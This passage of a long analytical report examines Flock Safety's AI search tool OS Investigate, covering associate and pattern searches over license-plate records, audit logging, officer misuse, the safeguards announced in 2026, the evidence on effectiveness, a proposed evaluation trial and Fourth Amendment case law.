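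### Cars that follow and cars that travel together

Langley's armored-truck example, which Perry describes, is the strongest case for this kind of search because the target plate belongs to the possible victim, so police don't start by treating the driver as a suspect.

An armored truck also makes chance matches unlikely, because it keeps stopping. If it waits 10 minutes outside each business, most of the cars near it will have driven on by the time it leaves, and only a driver who also waited will be close behind. If 1% of the nearby cars are still within two minutes of the truck after each stop, and the stops are independent, only one in a million would remain after three stops. A guard's escort car might also remain, but a detective could rule that out with a phone call.

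The simple rule would lose most of this advantage. It gives the same three points to a car that waited through three stops as to one that happened to drive the same mile of highway. For this purpose, the software should count only co-appearances separated by a stop.

The tool is also useful against crews that use two cars. If police know that one car is stolen, a second car that travelled with it on the night of a burglary may belong to the thieves. On a quiet road, a single co-appearance is worth following up, because a camera that records 10 cars an hour at 3 a.m. would, on average, record fewer than one unrelated car in a four-minute window.

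But if the two cars passed only two cameras that night, the rule would exclude them for having fewer than three co-appearances. The threshold can include a couple of hundred commuters and still miss a pair of burglars. Experienced thieves could also evade the search by driving five minutes apart.

### Families, congregations and protests

Some people will appear on these lists because they know the target. A couple who drive separately to the same school event will co-appear, and so will parents who share a school run, friends who go fishing together and coworkers who leave after the same night shift. Neighbors on a street with one exit may pass the same camera within two minutes of each other every morning.

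Better scoring would remove the commuters but rank neighbors, coworkers, spouses and close friends higher. Weighting quiet places favors neighbors, weighting odd hours favors coworkers on the night shift, and rewarding a variety of places favors spouses and close friends. The Next Web cautions that an inferred link does not mean two owners know each other. Even a perfect score, which linked only people who do, would reveal the target's private relationships without providing evidence that any of those people had committed a crime.

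People who attend the same religious service can end up on each other's lists of associates. Suppose 150 cars reach a mosque or church at random times within the same 20 minutes each week, and all pass one camera. Any two of them have about a 19% chance of passing within two minutes of each other. Seven days of records contain only one service, so no two cars would do this three times. If an agency keeps records for 12 weeks, about 60 members of the congregation would qualify as any one worshipper's associates, and the tool would list 20 of them.

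Drivers who leave the same parking lot after a protest march may follow each other past three cameras on the way out of town. If an officer then entered an organizer's plate, the tool might return a full list of 20 marchers, so this search raises the issue of freedom of association as well as privacy. The activist website Have I Been Flocked? already tracks ordinary Flock searches whose stated reason mentions protests, religious gatherings, journalists or political organizing. A search that mentions a protest might be about an assault there, so each one would need checking. But officers who run such searches by plate or description could also run them by association.

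The list also multiplies the number of people whose records police may open. One plate can lead to a workup on five or six people, so a list of 20 associates could lead to workups on more than 100. Some associates will have relatives with police records, which may make a chance co-appearance look significant.

Flock could keep the search but reduce the harm by replacing "associates" with "vehicles seen nearby" and showing beside each plate the number of separate trips, the places and hours, and the number of co-appearances expected by chance. An officer who saw "3 co-appearances, 2.2 expected" would have little reason to look up the driver. The reported rule gives a rank and a label, and the label is more likely than the rank to end up in a police report.

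## Who may search, what is logged and how misuse is caught

OS Investigate can produce a misleading list even when an officer uses it properly. Some officers have also misused searches of Flock's existing records, often to follow a former partner, and a tool that finds people by their movements could make that easier. Police departments can restrict who runs a search and afterwards check the audit log, which records who searched, when, for what and the reason they gave.

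### Permissions and stated reasons

WIRED reportedly found that 41 of the 69 prewritten prompts need no special permission. The other 28 presumably require it, but neither Gizmodo nor The Next Web reports what that permission is or who grants it. A department might give it to every detective or only to a few analysts.

If the permission controls only the ready-made prompt, an officer without the permission could type the same request by hand. Retyping would not help if the permission controls the functions behind the prompt, such as the search of commercial identity databases. Flock would have to enforce that limit on its servers, which no outsider has examined.

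The tool's form seems to accept almost any typed reason for a search, but Flock has made the rules for giving a reason stricter in its ordinary search. TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026) describes a letter from Flock's chief legal officer to Senator Josh Hawley, who was investigating the company. According to the letter, typed reasons were not always specific enough, so Flock replaced them with a drop-down menu of categories based on the FBI's crime-reporting system. The ACLU (2026) described a drop-down menu on August 13, so the test tool, with its typed field, may have lacked a control the ordinary search already had.

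### Misuse of existing plate readers

In early August 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that at least 50 officers had been accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing plate readers, in many cases to stalk girlfriends and ex-wives. Flock's cameras were involved in 46 of the cases, according to The Next Web. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* adds that the newspaper confirmed over a dozen more cases in about a week.

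In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, Marlow (2026) cites a separate tally by the Institute for Justice. As of September 3, it listed dozens of reports of police using plate readers to stalk romantic interests. The two lists probably overlap, so adding them would count some officers twice.

Both lists include only known cases. Flock told Hawley that it does not keep "a single consolidated count of confirmed customer misuse" and that its customers decide whether a search was justified.

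The logs have revealed some cases of misuse. In August, the Savannah Police Department in Georgia fired six employees, including four officers. It accused them of searching for friends and family and of letting an outside officer use the city's cameras. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that the department learned of this through Flock's audit function, which was then voluntary. Flock links the same function to the arrests of several other officers.

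Langley uses such cases to defend the company. McGraw Hill's *Flock CEO Apologizes for Cases Where Surveillance Technology Abused* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't think that Flock created police abuse," and he called Flock the first company to build tools for finding it. He is right that a log can prove misuse that would otherwise leave no trace. But the ACLU points out that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether Flock catches 95% of them or 5%.

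A log also does little to prevent misuse if nobody reads it in time. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Marci Bakely's former boyfriend, a police chief in Georgia, searched for her plate hundreds of times before prosecutors charged him with stalking. Each search should have been logged, but that did not stop him from continuing.

Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for an association of Massachusetts police chiefs, told Security Management for its article *Clocking Flock* that the certainty of a review deters officers more than the size of the penalty. He recommends that supervisors compare the reasons officers give for searches with case records, and audit at random times. He says they should look for searches not tied to a case, searches officers make about themselves, and searches for the plates of spouses, former partners and relatives, especially outside working hours.

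These checks work best when the officer has entered a plate. With OS Investigate, an officer could ask for the cars seen most often in the evenings on the street where his ex-wife lives. Her plate would appear in the results without his having entered it. The results might also include the cars of people who often visit her.

### What the log of a Texas search left out

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Texas police had searched Flock cameras nationwide for a woman and logged a reason that began "had an abortion", according to the ACLU. Texas bans abortion in most circumstances. The log showed the officer's purpose and that the search covered data on millions of people.

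The log did not show whether police saw the woman as a suspect or as someone in danger. The police report, which 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* quotes, calls her "the victim". According to the report, deputies had received several different locations for her and her children and could not reach her. The cameras had recorded her in Dallas, but not recently. The log did not include that result or show that her partner had prompted the investigation.

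The ACLU accuses the police of lying about the search. The sheriff's office used Draft One, an AI tool for writing police reports, for parts of its account, so an auditor reading the report would have been reading some text written by a language model.

The case became public because an officer typed a candid reason for the search. The new drop-down menu prevents nonsense entries, but it would have required the officer to pick a standard category instead, and the entry might have looked like thousands of others.

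### The safeguards of August 13, 2026

About a week after the *Post*'s report, Langley announced a package of changes, six of which affect what police can search and how departments supervise searches. The table combines his post with accounts in TechSpot, Rankin and Lauer, and The Philadelphia Inquirer.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who can override it | When it becomes mandatory | Status in early December 2026 |
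|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day default retention | A new customer signs up, or an existing one opts in | The agency, with approval from elected officials for a longer period | Never | In effect for new customers |
| Evidence Mode | A detective preserves records for an active case | The detective decides whether to use it | Never | Due within weeks of the announcement; launch unconfirmed |
| Offense filtering | An outside agency searches a city's cameras | The city that owns the cameras | Never | Menu of reasons in place by September; filter unconfirmed |
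| Audit Assistance | Software detects unusual searches | The agency's administrator, who reviews each flag | End of 2026 | Available since April; deadline still ahead |
| Proactive lockout | A user's searches meet Flock's criteria for abnormal behavior | The administrator, who can restore access | No date in Langley's post | Still in development in late September |
| Case codes | An officer starts a search | The officer's agency, in an emergency | End of 2026 | Optional since July 2025; deadline still ahead |

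The mandatory measures apply to law enforcement customers. Capelouto (2026) points out in *Flock tightens guardrails aimed at stopping cops from abusing its license plate* that businesses and homeowners associations also buy Flock's cameras, often with less oversight.

### Seven days of records and a 14-day prompt

Of the six measures, shorter retention protects drivers most, because nobody can misuse a record that has been deleted. But few agencies will get the new default automatically. Existing customers keep their current retention periods unless they opt in, and The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days* reports Langley's statement that the company rarely adds new cities.

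Raleigh, North Carolina, is already a Flock customer and keeps records for 30 days, according to the city's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. If it used OS Investigate, those records would fully cover both the 14-day witness prompt and a search for associates over 20 workdays. The 20-day search would include far more unrelated commuters than a search over five workdays.

If an agency has only seven days of records, the tool might label a car "most seen in the last 14 days" based on one week of data. A good design would show the dates the tool actually searched.

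Shared cameras make this worse. Suppose a town keeps records from its cameras for seven days, a neighboring city keeps records from its own for 30, and an officer runs the 14-day prompt across both. A driver who passes one camera a day would have seven sightings in the town but 14 in the city, so the tool would rank city residents higher only because of the retention setting.

Langley justifies seven days by saying that more than 90% of police searches without a full plate happen within a week. Pattern searches also start without a full plate, so a week would probably be enough for most of them. But the figure reflects how officers search now, and prompts that suggest 14 days could change their habits.

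The ACLU called the shorter default a possible step in the right direction but recommends 48 hours. The Institute for Justice (2026) objects that police departments still decide how long to keep records. Langley thinks each community should choose its own period and describes existing ones as "democratically approved". Flock caps retention at one year, and about 3% of its police customers keep records for more than 30 days.

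In *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the change to retention the most consequential of the changes. EFF noted that Flock has sometimes charged for longer retention periods, which could discourage cities from choosing them, but asked what would stop the company from reversing the policy. British police keep plate records far longer, for 12 months, but a statute and national policing standards govern access to them, according to The Next Web. A supplier cannot change those rules by itself.

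### How much Evidence Mode would keep

Evidence Mode lets police keep records that would otherwise expire. Langley says a detective uses it to preserve specific records as evidence for an active investigation. The ACLU quotes a separate Flock statement that seems broader, "when a search is tied to a case number, that data is preserved", which could mean that the software keeps records automatically.

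Once Flock requires case codes, nearly every search would have a case number, so under the broader reading nearly every search would preserve data. The ACLU warned that Flock could indefinitely keep everything police search. Even if the software kept only the matches, many would involve people police do not suspect of anything.

For a single plate, those matches might be a few dozen sightings of one car. But the shop search in the earlier example returned the cars of about 10,000 innocent drivers, and saving its matches would keep all of their records past the seven-day limit. So the tool should save nothing from a pattern search until a detective has selected individual vehicles and recorded why.

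In August, Langley promised Evidence Mode "in the coming weeks." His post now shows a November 11 date above the original one but still has the same wording. Either the feature was late or nobody had updated the text.

### Offense filtering

Offense filtering lets a city decide which offenses other agencies may search its cameras for. It could, for example, allow searches for stolen vehicles and violent crime but block those for immigration enforcement. The filter depends on the reason the searching officer gives, and that officer may work for an agency the city knows little about.

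The ACLU points to a tool that Flock introduced in June 2025 to block impermissible searches, such as abortion-related ones in states that protect reproductive health data. Officers found that they could get past it by entering "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason. Flock's solution is the drop-down menu, but the ACLU says a menu simply gives officers a list of acceptable reasons, whether or not the one they pick is true. EFF also expects officers to get around the filter easily.

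The menu still has some value, because an officer who picks a false category has made a specific false statement that an investigator can check, unlike one who enters "hehehe".

Even an honest officer will find it harder to choose a category for a pattern search. A request for cars that visited three shops in three days could concern theft, fraud or no particular crime. If the search covers cameras from 40 agencies with different filters, the category also affects how many results come back. Officers will soon learn which categories return the most and may start to choose them for that reason.

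The filter also covers only camera data, so blocking immigration searches of a city's plate records does not stop a commercial database from supplying a driver's address.

### Audit Assistance and lockouts

Flock launched Audit Assistance on April 16, 2026, according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). It scans officers' searches for suspicious behavior, such as repeated searches for one plate or a burst of searches in the middle of the night, and alerts an agency administrator. More than a third of Flock's customers had adopted it by August.

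Flock won't disclose the full criteria, saying that would help officers avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a confidential test. The ACLU wants an independent evaluator to measure how much misuse the tool catches. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told The Philadelphia Inquirer that departments should not let the tool replace human audits until there is evidence that it works.

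An evaluator could test the software fairly easily by running it on old logs in which investigators have already confirmed misuse, then counting how many of those cases it flags and how many legitimate searches it flags.

Someone then has to act on the alerts, and the Institute for Justice says its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, has shown that understaffed auditors cannot review logs effectively. In some towns the administrator is the police chief, and chiefs are among the officers who have been fired or charged over misuse. In response, Langley says mayors and city managers should press for regular audits or bring in outside law enforcement. *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators* (Robles, 2026) reports that Hawley criticized plate-reader companies for relying on agencies to police themselves.

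Proactive lockout would suspend an officer's access if their searches met the criteria, until an administrator had reviewed them. This could stop a stalker after the tenth search instead of the hundredth. It could also lock out a detective looking for a kidnapped child at 3 a.m., so the agency would need an administrator on call. Langley wrote that Flock "will institute" the lockout, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the company was still considering it.

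OS Investigate would make abnormal behavior harder to define, because its overnight work looks very much like an officer running a burst of searches in the middle of the night. If Audit Assistance counted the tool's searches as the officer's own, administrators could receive so many false alarms that they stopped reading them. But if it ignored the tool's searches, an officer could avoid attention by letting the tool search instead.

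A lockout would also have to cancel any work the officer already set up. Otherwise, a hot list the tool built for him could keep sending alerts to a colleague.

### Case codes when there is no suspect

Under the new rule, an officer must link each search to a case before running it by entering a code from the department's records system. Langley resisted requiring this for a year and later said "we got this one wrong", according to The Next Web. Agencies can bypass the rule in an emergency, and Flock will flag every such search for an administrator.

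If officers followed the rule honestly, it would stop them from running the witness and repeat-arrest prompts without a case.

But a code shows only that a case exists, and police departments have many open cases. Langley does not say whether the software checks that a code is genuine or only that the officer has entered something. Even a genuine code may have little to do with the search. Marlow asked senators to imagine an officer asking an AI for the ten most suspicious vehicles that drove to a senator's political event. If somebody had reported a stolen phone there, the officer would have a valid case number for the request.

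A supervisor can check a plate search by opening the case file and seeing whether the plate is connected to the case. A pattern search has no plate to check, but the supervisor can still compare the place and time of the crime with the area and dates searched and ask, for example, why a burglary on one street required two weeks of records from the whole neighborhood.

Flock could build this check into the tool. The software could read the place and time from the case file and search only within, say, half a mile and two hours of them. An officer who wanted a wider search would have to explain why and get an administrator's approval.

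The ACLU doubts that applying the requirement to everyone will fix the problem, because officers have already found ways around having to state a reason. Flock says results from agencies using the option have been "promising", but Langley's post gives no figures. Isaacs welcomed the change but said the law should require it. EFF and the Institute for Justice want police to get a warrant instead. The institute's Alasdair Whitney told senators that a warrant was "the bare minimum", according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Langley has conceded the need for a case number but not for a warrant.

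### One request, many searches

An ordinary plate search leaves one entry in the log, but a single request to OS Investigate can set off many searches. For the prompt that orders three workups, the model might search arrest records once and then run five searches on each person, for a total of 16. It might also search for their relatives.

The log needs to record both the officer's request and, as separate entries, the 16 searches it produced, with a shared number to connect them. The request alone is one sentence with no names, so an auditor could not tell from it whose phone numbers and relatives the model had looked up. If the log held only the searches, she would see the names but might not realize that a single request had produced them.

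Langley told Police1 that a person can recreate everything the tool does, so Flock may store each step. Even if a detective can open those steps inside an investigation, they may not appear in the log that an administrator reviews or that a city releases under a public-records request.

The software would presumably copy the officer's case code and stated reason to all 16 log entries. A search for a suspect's sister would then appear justified, even though no officer had decided it was necessary. The log should record whether each search came from an officer or the model.

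Every log entry also needs the officer's name. The logs from Dunwoody, Georgia, already contain searches by an account called "Flock Intelligence", which does not identify a person. If OS Investigate used a shared account, an auditor could not tell which officer had started a search.

Even a complete list of searches would not show everyone the tool had examined. Drivers can use the Have I Been Flocked site to see whether police have searched for their plate. The Next Web reports that the site's organizers sent public-records requests for audit logs to more than 6,500 agencies, and that they caution the data is incomplete and often redacted. A driver who appeared among 10,000 matches for a shop search would not find that search on the site, because nobody had entered her plate.

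Storing every result would let her find out, but it would also keep a copy of where those 10,000 drivers had been. A better compromise is to record the number of matches and the plates that an officer opened or the model looked up. The log would then show whom police examined more closely without preserving everyone else's movements.

Logs can also leak personal information. *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, from the anti-Flock campaign site Have I Been Flocked, reports that a Houston police search entry containing a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history went to more than 3,000 agencies. Officers write to OS Investigate in ordinary sentences, so they have even more room to include such details.

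### Whether the safeguards cover OS Investigate

Langley promised case codes for "all law enforcement searches", which on a plain reading includes searches through OS Investigate. But his post does not mention the tool, and days later Flock's spokesperson called it a product separate from the plate readers. If it is separate, rules for plate-reader searches may not apply to it. The Next Web points out that Flock designed the August controls around searches that a person starts.

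Some of Flock's existing safeguards would probably apply to OS Investigate. Once Flock deletes a camera record, none of its products can use it unless Evidence Mode or OS Investigate has kept a copy. Offense filters should also work if Flock enforces them where it stores the camera records. Case codes and audits are less certain to apply, because Flock would have to connect them to the tool's own screens and functions.

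Retention limits and offense filters would not affect the tool's other data. A seven-day limit on camera records does not remove a ten-year-old arrest from a police database or an old address from a data broker's files. Among the August measures, the main protections for those records would be case codes and audits, the two that Flock would have to deliberately extend to OS Investigate.

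## What police gain from plate readers and AI searches

How strictly to limit these searches depends partly on how much they help police. Langley says they help a great deal. He says a detective with a new case spends hours searching cameras, dispatch logs and police files one after another, and that detectives never get a break in more than half of investigations. He told Fortune (2026) that Flock gives investigators "leads they didn't have before".

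The police chief of Yakima, Washington, called Flock's cameras the "greatest thing since DNA", according to Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024). In *Building Better Communities with Flock Safety* (Ulevitch, Langley and McMahill, 2024), an interview published by the investment firm a16z, which backs Flock, Las Vegas sheriff Kevin McMahill describes a shooting outside a high school. He says his detectives knew only that two cars had been involved, then Flock switched on cameras that were already in place, and they solved the case. CNN's Clare Duffy reports that the police chief in Providence, Rhode Island, credited Flock with helping to locate the suspect in the Brown University shooting.

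Support for OS Investigate itself is more guarded. According to Engadget, the serving officer who was uneasy about the witness search still wanted police to use every tool, and Buchodi thought it might be useful.

Supporters tend to treat three claims as one: that plate readers help solve crimes, that joining records saves investigators time, and that pattern searches and associate lists find offenders whom police would otherwise miss. There is reasonable evidence that plate readers help with car theft, little evidence on time savings, and apparently none on pattern searches.

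### Flock's figures on solved crimes

In February 2024, Flock claimed that police solve 10% of reported crime in the United States using its technology. The figure came from a white paper by two Flock employees and two academics. Between April and June 2023, Flock asked its police customers how many crimes they had solved with plate readers, then compared the answers with FBI crime data. It removed minor offenses and incomplete answers, which left 123 agencies, and extended the results to the whole country.

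The paper also used regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with others. Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime… So Long As Flock Controls* quotes the main result, that one additional camera per officer is associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve. In the 2024 interview, Langley said the Las Vegas force had 6,000 officers and about 180 cameras, which is only 0.03 cameras per officer. If the relationship were causal and held at that scale, those cameras would raise the clearance rate by less than 0.3%.

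Six criminal justice academics told Forbes that they found the study's conclusions problematic. Jeffrey Fagan, a law professor at Columbia, doubted that it would survive peer review. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that Flock's customers are not a random sample. In *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, 404 Media quotes Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, one of the academics on the paper, as saying that he "would have done things much differently". He said police departments' data were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis.

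Flock has since raised its estimate of the share of reported crime that police solve using its technology. In July 2025, it gave New Mexico legislators slides that put the share at 15%. Flock's Josh Thomas later told the television station GBH that police use Flock to solve 800,000 to a million crimes a year, or 20 to 25% of all reported crime. But in January 2024, Langley had said that 2,200 crimes a day, about 800,000 a year, was around 10%. The low end of Thomas's range is almost the same number of crimes, so the percentage could have doubled only if total reported crime halved in between or Flock changed which crimes it counts.

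Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), a survey of nearly 700 agencies, has the newest figures. It estimates that Flock technology, including drones and gunshot detectors, assisted in 20% of the cases that police cleared in its customers' areas. The share of all reported crimes is smaller, because police clear only a minority of them. If they clear 40%, for example, then 20% of cleared cases is 8% of reported crimes.

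The 20% figure is based on estimates by 307 agencies. Flock weighted each answer by the agency's FBI crime figures, so a big city counts more than a small town, but weighting doesn't make the estimates more accurate. An agency may also count a case as assisted when the camera only confirmed what detectives already knew.

Flock used the same survey to estimate that it had supported about a million investigations in 2025, including some where it provided only a lead. The company calls these totals "directional estimates". Langley nevertheless claimed that Flock had "solved" a million crimes. CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* concluded that the company's methodology undercuts his claim.

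Flock's local success stories have had similar problems. In San Marino, California, residential burglaries fell from 32 in the first five months of 2020 to seven in the same months of 2021, after the cameras arrived. Flock advertised a 70% drop in all crime there. Forbes found that the town had 60 residential burglaries in 2019 and 63 in 2023, and that serious crime overall had barely changed. The police chief said the 70% figure was wrong, though he found the cameras useful for finding suspects and ruling out false leads.

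### What independent studies found

The best recent evidence is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers. They summarize it in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine. They compared crime in the jurisdictions of 216 police agencies, which had activated their first fixed plate readers at different times, with crime in about 1,800 other jurisdictions of similar population. Flock Safety says in *Independent Study* (2026) that it supplied the installation dates but did not fund the work or influence its design.

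In the year after the cameras went live, vehicle theft fell about 11% relative to the other agencies. Other property crime did not fall by as much, so a general drop in crime is a less likely explanation. Clearances of vehicle theft rose about 16%. Nationally, police cleared 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023. For an agency starting at that rate, a 16% increase would mean about 13 more solved thefts per 1,000.

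The cameras don't account for all of that increase, because clearances had begun rising a few months before the agencies switched them on. Mourtgos and Adams say departments often buy plate readers as part of a wider push against car theft. Such a push could also explain some of the fall in thefts and, like the cameras, would leave other property crime largely unchanged. Thefts fell most where they had been worst. Cameras may help most in those places, but unusually bad years also tend to be followed by better ones.

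Ingraham (2026) argues in *Do Flock cameras actually reduce crime?*, a commentary for the Institute for Justice, that a recent study of Flock cameras and crime is too limited to support firm conclusions. The study's limitations do leave the exact size of the effect uncertain, but its comparison with 1,800 other agencies is much better evidence than the before-and-after figures that police and Flock usually cite.

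Uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons can overstate how much plate readers help police recover stolen cars. In Eugene, Oregon, police recovered stolen vehicles in an average of 15.3 hours after they began using plate readers, down from nearly 50 hours in 2024, according to Right Now Oregon (2025). Police described this as 30% faster, although a fall from 50 hours to 15.3 is about 69%. Mourtgos and Adams found a much smaller gain. Among cars that police recovered, the typical recovery came about six hours sooner, and the cameras did not detectably improve the return of stolen cars overall. Uncontrolled comparisons can also understate the benefit. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* reports that the city's clearance rates fell despite its many cameras, but the rates might have fallen further without the cameras.

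Research on plate readers is still scarce. In *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR)*, Shjarback and Sarkos (2025) count only a few rigorous evaluations of whether the technology reduces crime. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (2019) examined whether a large fixed network in one city changed how often and how quickly detectives closed cases. Mourtgos and Adams therefore overstate somewhat when they say they believe their later study is the first evaluation of fixed plate-reader networks.

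The studies with the strongest designs are two older randomized experiments on readers mounted on patrol cars. Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent cars with readers to places with frequent vehicle theft and detected no effect on theft. In the other experiment, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), the readers led to more recoveries and arrests, but thefts did not fall. A fixed camera watches a road all day, so it might deter thieves where an occasional patrol did not.

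All of this supports using plate readers against car theft, where police usually know the plate they are looking for. It provides much less evidence about using them to investigate burglary or murder.

### How much time joined records save

Combining records should save a detective time, since she can type one request instead of five. How much time it saves depends on how long she spends checking the results.

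Flock's main example is the Baldwin County gas station theft that Nova linked to five unsolved cases. Langley doesn't say how long the search took, how long it would have taken by hand, or how many hours the detectives spent confirming the links.

Langley gives more detail about Smart Sort, which narrows a FreeForm search after an officer marks about a dozen photographs as good or bad matches. In one test, it reduced thousands of vehicles to 169 within minutes. If the original list had 5,000 photographs and an officer spent five seconds on each, looking through them all would take almost seven hours, compared with about 14 minutes for 169. That saves a lot of time if the right car is among the 169, but Langley doesn't say whether it was.

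Police departments may not have the data to measure how much time these tools save. Lieutenant David Richardson of the police in Lexington, Kentucky, told Forbes that he expected Flock to help solve cases faster rather than reduce crime. But his department didn't record how long it took to identify a suspect after a crime, and he said that too many things affect that time for it to be measured.

Fast searches can also create more work. Suppose OS Investigate saves a detective three hours of searching but returns 20 names, and she needs 15 minutes to rule out each one. Ruling them all out takes five hours, two more than the tool saved. The tool should save the most time on narrow requests with answers she can check quickly, such as finding every report that mentions a particular plate.

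### Whether pattern searches find more offenders

No published evaluation appears to have tested whether OS Investigate's pattern searches or associate lists help police find offenders they would otherwise miss. Langley's examples of the stolen goods on the Bay Bridge and the armored-truck robberies show how police might use the tool, but he gives no results from either. The two agents who spoke about the Border Patrol's similar program disagreed about how well it works.

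The evidence on car theft doesn't show whether pattern searches help police identify offenders. An officer can confirm a stolen-car alert by reading the plate, but reading the plates of cars found in a pattern search doesn't tell her which drivers committed a crime.

In the 2024 interview, Langley said officers used to go "fishing" by driving around high-crime neighborhoods looking for suspicious people. With Flock, he said, they could wait for "the ding in the car" that signaled a stolen vehicle nearby, which he considered fairer as well as more efficient. A search for frequent visitors to a neighborhood, with no crime specified, is much closer to the fishing he said Flock had replaced.

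Searches based on the times and places of known crimes may still work well. But good results from them would not justify the shop or witness prompts, so evaluators should report results for each kind of search separately.

### Flock's collection of solved cases

In November 2026, Flock opened a searchable "Solved Story Hub" with a map of more than 3,000 cases. In *From missing children to homicide suspects*, Roebuck (2026) describes the hub as a collection of investigations in which police used Flock technology to find suspects, stolen vehicles and missing people.

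Such a collection can show that the technology has helped in real cases and what kinds of crime police use it for. Researchers could also pick 100 of the cases at random, ask the departments for the files, and work out which search produced the lead and whether detectives already had the same information from another source. If some of the cases came from OS Investigate, the files might provide the first real examples of what it can do.

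But the map can't show how often the technology works, because it lists only successes. It would look the same whether police needed 10,000 searches or 10 million to solve 3,000 cases. It also gives no error rate, because mistakes such as the San Diego arrests over the wrong red Alfa Romeo wouldn't appear on it.

Flock also decides which stories to publish. According to Techdirt's summary of 404 Media's reporting, the company recommended particular police departments to Nhan and his colleague for a later study, and Nhan told one department he hoped to see a "big swing" in its figures.

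### A trial that would measure the tool's value

Evaluators could start with a test that affects no drivers. When someone reports a robbery or burglary, OS Investigate would run a pattern search and the evaluators would seal the results so that no detective saw them. If police later solved the crime by other means, the evaluators would open the results and check whether the offender's car was listed, how high it ranked and how many other cars were listed. They would need permission to keep the results past the normal retention period, and would have to delete them afterwards. The test would cover only crimes that police can solve without the tool, which may be the easier ones.

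If the offenders' cars turned up often enough, a randomized trial could follow. Evaluators would randomly assign new cases to two groups. Detectives would use ordinary plate searches in both groups but OS Investigate in only one, so any difference between the groups would come from the new tool. Crimes that seem to be by the same gang should go into the same group, since a lead in one could solve the others.

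The evaluators would have to define what they count before they start. A lead is any person or vehicle a detective looks into. It becomes a confirmed lead when separate evidence, such as a fingerprint or stolen goods, connects that person to the crime. An arrest alone should not count, since police in Toledo jailed a driver over a misread plate. Reviewers who don't know which group a case belongs to should decide which leads are confirmed. The count of innocent people should include relatives and associates whose records the tool opened, and officer hours should include the time detectives spend checking results.

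The figures below are invented to show what such a trial might find.

| | Ordinary methods | With OS Investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 900 |
| Leads generated | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Cases with a confirmed lead | 135 | 180 |
| Innocent people whose records police opened | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Officer hours | 9,000 | 8,100 |

In this example, the tool helps with 45 more cases and saves 900 hours. Police also look into 18,000 more innocent people, or 400 for each additional case. A city council might accept that ratio for murders but not for shoplifting, so the evaluators should publish separate results for each type of crime.

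With 900 cases in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 20% in the share of cases with a confirmed lead. A few test agencies might need a year or more to reach that many cases, depending on their size. Lum, Koper and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, judge plate readers by their effect on public confidence as well as public safety, so the evaluators should also survey residents before and after the trial.

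Flock's waitlist page mentions "independent research partners", who could run both tests. These researchers should choose the agencies themselves and publish their methods in advance. Flock should agree beforehand to let them publish the results even if the tool performs badly.

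## Whether such searches are lawful without a warrant

EFF and the Institute for Justice want police to get a warrant before they search plate-reader records. Whether police already need one depends on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". If a lookup counts as a search under the amendment, police usually have to show a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. They must also describe what they want to search, a requirement called particularity. The amendment doesn't require police to have any reason for a lookup that doesn't count as a search.

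No court is known to have ruled on OS Investigate. Courts have ruled many times on plate readers, mostly in favor of the police. But most of those rulings came before *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about phone locations that makes the earlier rulings less secure as precedent.

### From one sighting to a record of movements

An officer who reads a license plate on the street is not conducting a search, because anyone there could read it. In United States v. Knotts (1983), police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements. Police may also look up a plate's owner. In Kansas v. Glover (2020), the Court upheld an officer's stop of a truck whose registered owner had no valid license. The officer had assumed that the owner was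 driving.

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, even though much of his travel had been in public. Police had rarely followed anyone for weeks because it cost so much, so people could reasonably expect not to be tracked that way. Phone records let police do it cheaply, for anyone, and for days that have already passed. The Court said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras. The decision left unclear whether plate readers should be treated like those cameras or like phone records.

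In 2021, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, Maryland and three other states, applied Carpenter to aerial photography in Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore. Planes had photographed about 90% of Baltimore for up to 12 hours a day, and the city's contractor kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared as a single pixel, and the planes did not fly at night. The court still held, by eight votes to seven, that using the images was a search, because police could follow a pixel to a house and identify the person from other sources, including plate readers.

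The Baltimore ruling is relevant to OS Investigate because both the Baltimore program and the tool combine location records with sources that identify people. But the Baltimore planes recorded whole journeys, while plate readers record a car only when it passes a camera.

### Chatrie and searches that start from a place

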